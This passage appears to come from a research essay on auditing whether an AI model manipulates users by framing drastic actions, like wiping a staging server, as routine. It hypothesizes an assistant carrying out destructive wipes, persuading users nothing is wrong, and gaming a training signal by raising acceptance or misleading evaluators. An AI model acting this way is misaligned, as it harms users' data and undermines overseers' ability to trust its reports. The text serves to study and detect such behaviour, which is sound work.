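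Blinded medical assessors sometimes have a similar disadvantage. In several of the trials with measurement scales, they judged photographs or videos while the unblinded doctor examined the patient in person. A difference between the two scores could reflect what each could see as well as what each knew about the treatment.

An investigator can give all three arms the same background, taken from records that the assistant didn't write, such as the team's policies. The difference between arms is also more reliable than the percentages, because everyone lacks the same context. But missing context can still distort that difference. A developer who knows what is on the server may not be misled by "routine housekeeping", so outsiders' answers could overstate the phrase's effect on her.

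The user's colleagues would know more, but they may already have read the messages. An investigator should also recruit people from the same population as the user, because results in India differed from those in the United States or Britain in 22 of 24 comparisons in the Google DeepMind experiment.

### Who writes the neutral notice?

Somebody has to decide which facts to include in the notice and how to word them. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) shows how easily a description can favor one option. In that study, language models and people chose between a safe option and a gamble, and could open seven cards with details such as cost, timing and side effects. According to the paper, most of these details counted against the gamble. Opening the cards could therefore give someone a reason, unrelated to the framing under study, to choose the safe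 option.

The same could happen with the staging server. A notice that begins with the 214 files makes the wipe sound reckless, and one that begins with a year of free space makes it sound sensible. Suppose 25 per cent of people expect the wipe after the first notice and 45 per cent after the second. The framing part is then 35 points with the first and 15 with the second. The choice of writer would change the result by 20 points, as much as the whole margin of error from sampling 200 people.

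An investigator could use notices written by two or three people and report the range. A program that lists the deleted files and the available alternatives would leave less to the writer's judgement, though someone would still have to choose what it reports.

Evaluators may also respond to who seems to have written a text. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people compared three explanations of a model's verdict on a claim, which were labeled only A, B and C and shown in random order. An investigator could similarly avoid telling people which text is meant to be neutral. But the assistant's messages should keep the assistant's name if the user saw it, because her trust in the assistant may be part of why the messages worked.

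### Framing that spreads

The comparison underestimates expectation-shaping if the unexposed evaluators have picked up the framing elsewhere. They may use the same assistant, work with people who do, or have seen advertisements that call its wipes routine. Suppose this raises the share who expect a wipe in the task-only arm from 10 to 30 per cent, while the share among those shown the assistant's messages stays at 60 per cent. The measured shift falls from 50 points to 30, although the assistant has influenced more people. If everyone comes to expect wipes, the two arms will not differ.

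The test therefore works better for one conversation than for years of normalisation across a whole population. An investigator could recruit people who have never used the assistant, or compare later groups' answers with those of an earlier group. Repeated surveys like those on phone searches can reveal a shift in expectations, but it may have causes other than the assistant.

In the *Study Protocol* for a trial of a slipped-disc treatment, the researchers plan to remind patients not to reveal which treatment they received. At the end, assessors will guess each patient's treatment, and the researchers will compare the share of correct guesses with the 50 per cent expected by chance. An investigator could run a similar check for leaks by showing evaluators in the task-only arm two descriptions of the wipe, one of them the assistant's, and asking which one the assistant used. If far more than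 half choose correctly, the framing has probably reached them, although some may just recognise how such assistants write.

### Drastic actions are rare

Recruiting more people makes the result for one incident more precise, but it barely helps estimate how often the assistant shapes expectations. Suppose the assistant takes a drastic action once in 10,000 sessions. A company with 100,000 sessions would have about ten incidents to study, and testing them all with 200 people per arm would take 6,000 judgements. Even if none of the ten showed any framing, the assistant could still be using it in up to about a quarter of such incidents (the 95 per cent upper confidence limit).

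Each evaluator could judge several incidents, as long as nobody saw the same one in two arms. But an evaluator who has read the assistant's reassuring messages about one server may be less surprised when the assistant wipes another. Simulated tasks would provide more cases, though the assistant may behave differently in them.

The company should also choose incidents by their effects, such as deleted files that had no other copy. If it studies only cases users complained about, it will miss those in which the assistant persuaded the user that nothing was wrong.

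### Language models as evaluators

Using language models in place of people could make the test much cheaper. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of the assistant's messages, and a company can use copies of the same evaluator in all three arms. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* examines whether multimodal language models could replace people in a related task, and checks whether the models' results rank three conditions in the same order as people's.

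Matching the order of the conditions would not be enough for the three-arm test, which depends on the sizes of the differences. With only three conditions, a random ranking also has a 1 in 6 chance of being right. The order of people's results varied between the paper's two tasks, since they did better without AI help than with an explanation that highlighted a case's important features on one task, and worse without it on the other.

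More seriously, the evaluator may share the assistant's framing before reading anything. If the company built both from the same model, the evaluator may expect the wipe because it would have done the same. The task-only arm might then show 40 per cent instead of 10, and the test would miss much of the assistant's influence. Training on similar data could produce the same bias in models from different companies.

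Using language models to simulate users can also distort the evidence. The Google DeepMind study found higher rates of manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated participants than with real people, probably because the two groups behave differently.

Language models are more useful for narrower tasks that people can check, such as finding manipulative phrases in the assistant's messages. The same study tested its language-model judge for this task against 5,401 labels from paid workers, as well as labels from experts and the researchers. It then used the judge only for conversations about public policy, the subject on which the researchers had validated it.

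### Audits and training

The test is safest as an audit whose results never affect the assistant's reward. Using it as a training signal would give the assistant a reason to influence what users accept as well as what they expect.

A designer might penalise the assistant for every percentage point by which framing raises expectation more than it raises acceptance. The assistant could close the example's 23-point gap by dropping the framing, or by using its messages to raise acceptance from 20 to 43 per cent. In the second case, the wipe would be just as destructive, but the results would look like successful persuasion. Models that learn to mislead their evaluators pose the same risk.

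A designer who wants to train on people's judgements could use only the answers of evaluators who never saw the assistant's messages. The assistant's wording then can't raise its reward. But it could still learn to prefer actions whose damage the notice leaves out, or to create conditions that the notice will report, such as a full disk. The method would also no longer measure expectation-shaping, because that requires a comparison with evaluators who did see the messages.

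Using the audit to choose which version of the assistant to release also creates some pressure to exploit it, though much less than thousands of training updates would. Using new evaluators and new incidents each time makes the audit harder to exploit. People should read a sample of the messages even when the percentages look good.

The answers from the task-only arm can also supply the credences for a fixed expectation model. But recruiting and questioning hundreds of people may take days, which is too slow to stop a wipe that is about to happen, so the assistant still needs permission before acting.

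This kind of audit also can't show why the assistant sent its messages. To investigate that, the company could train two copies of the assistant identically, except that one is scored against an expectation model that its messages can update and the other against a fixed model. If only the first copy learns to describe wipes as routine before carrying them out, the reward for lowering surprise is the likely cause.
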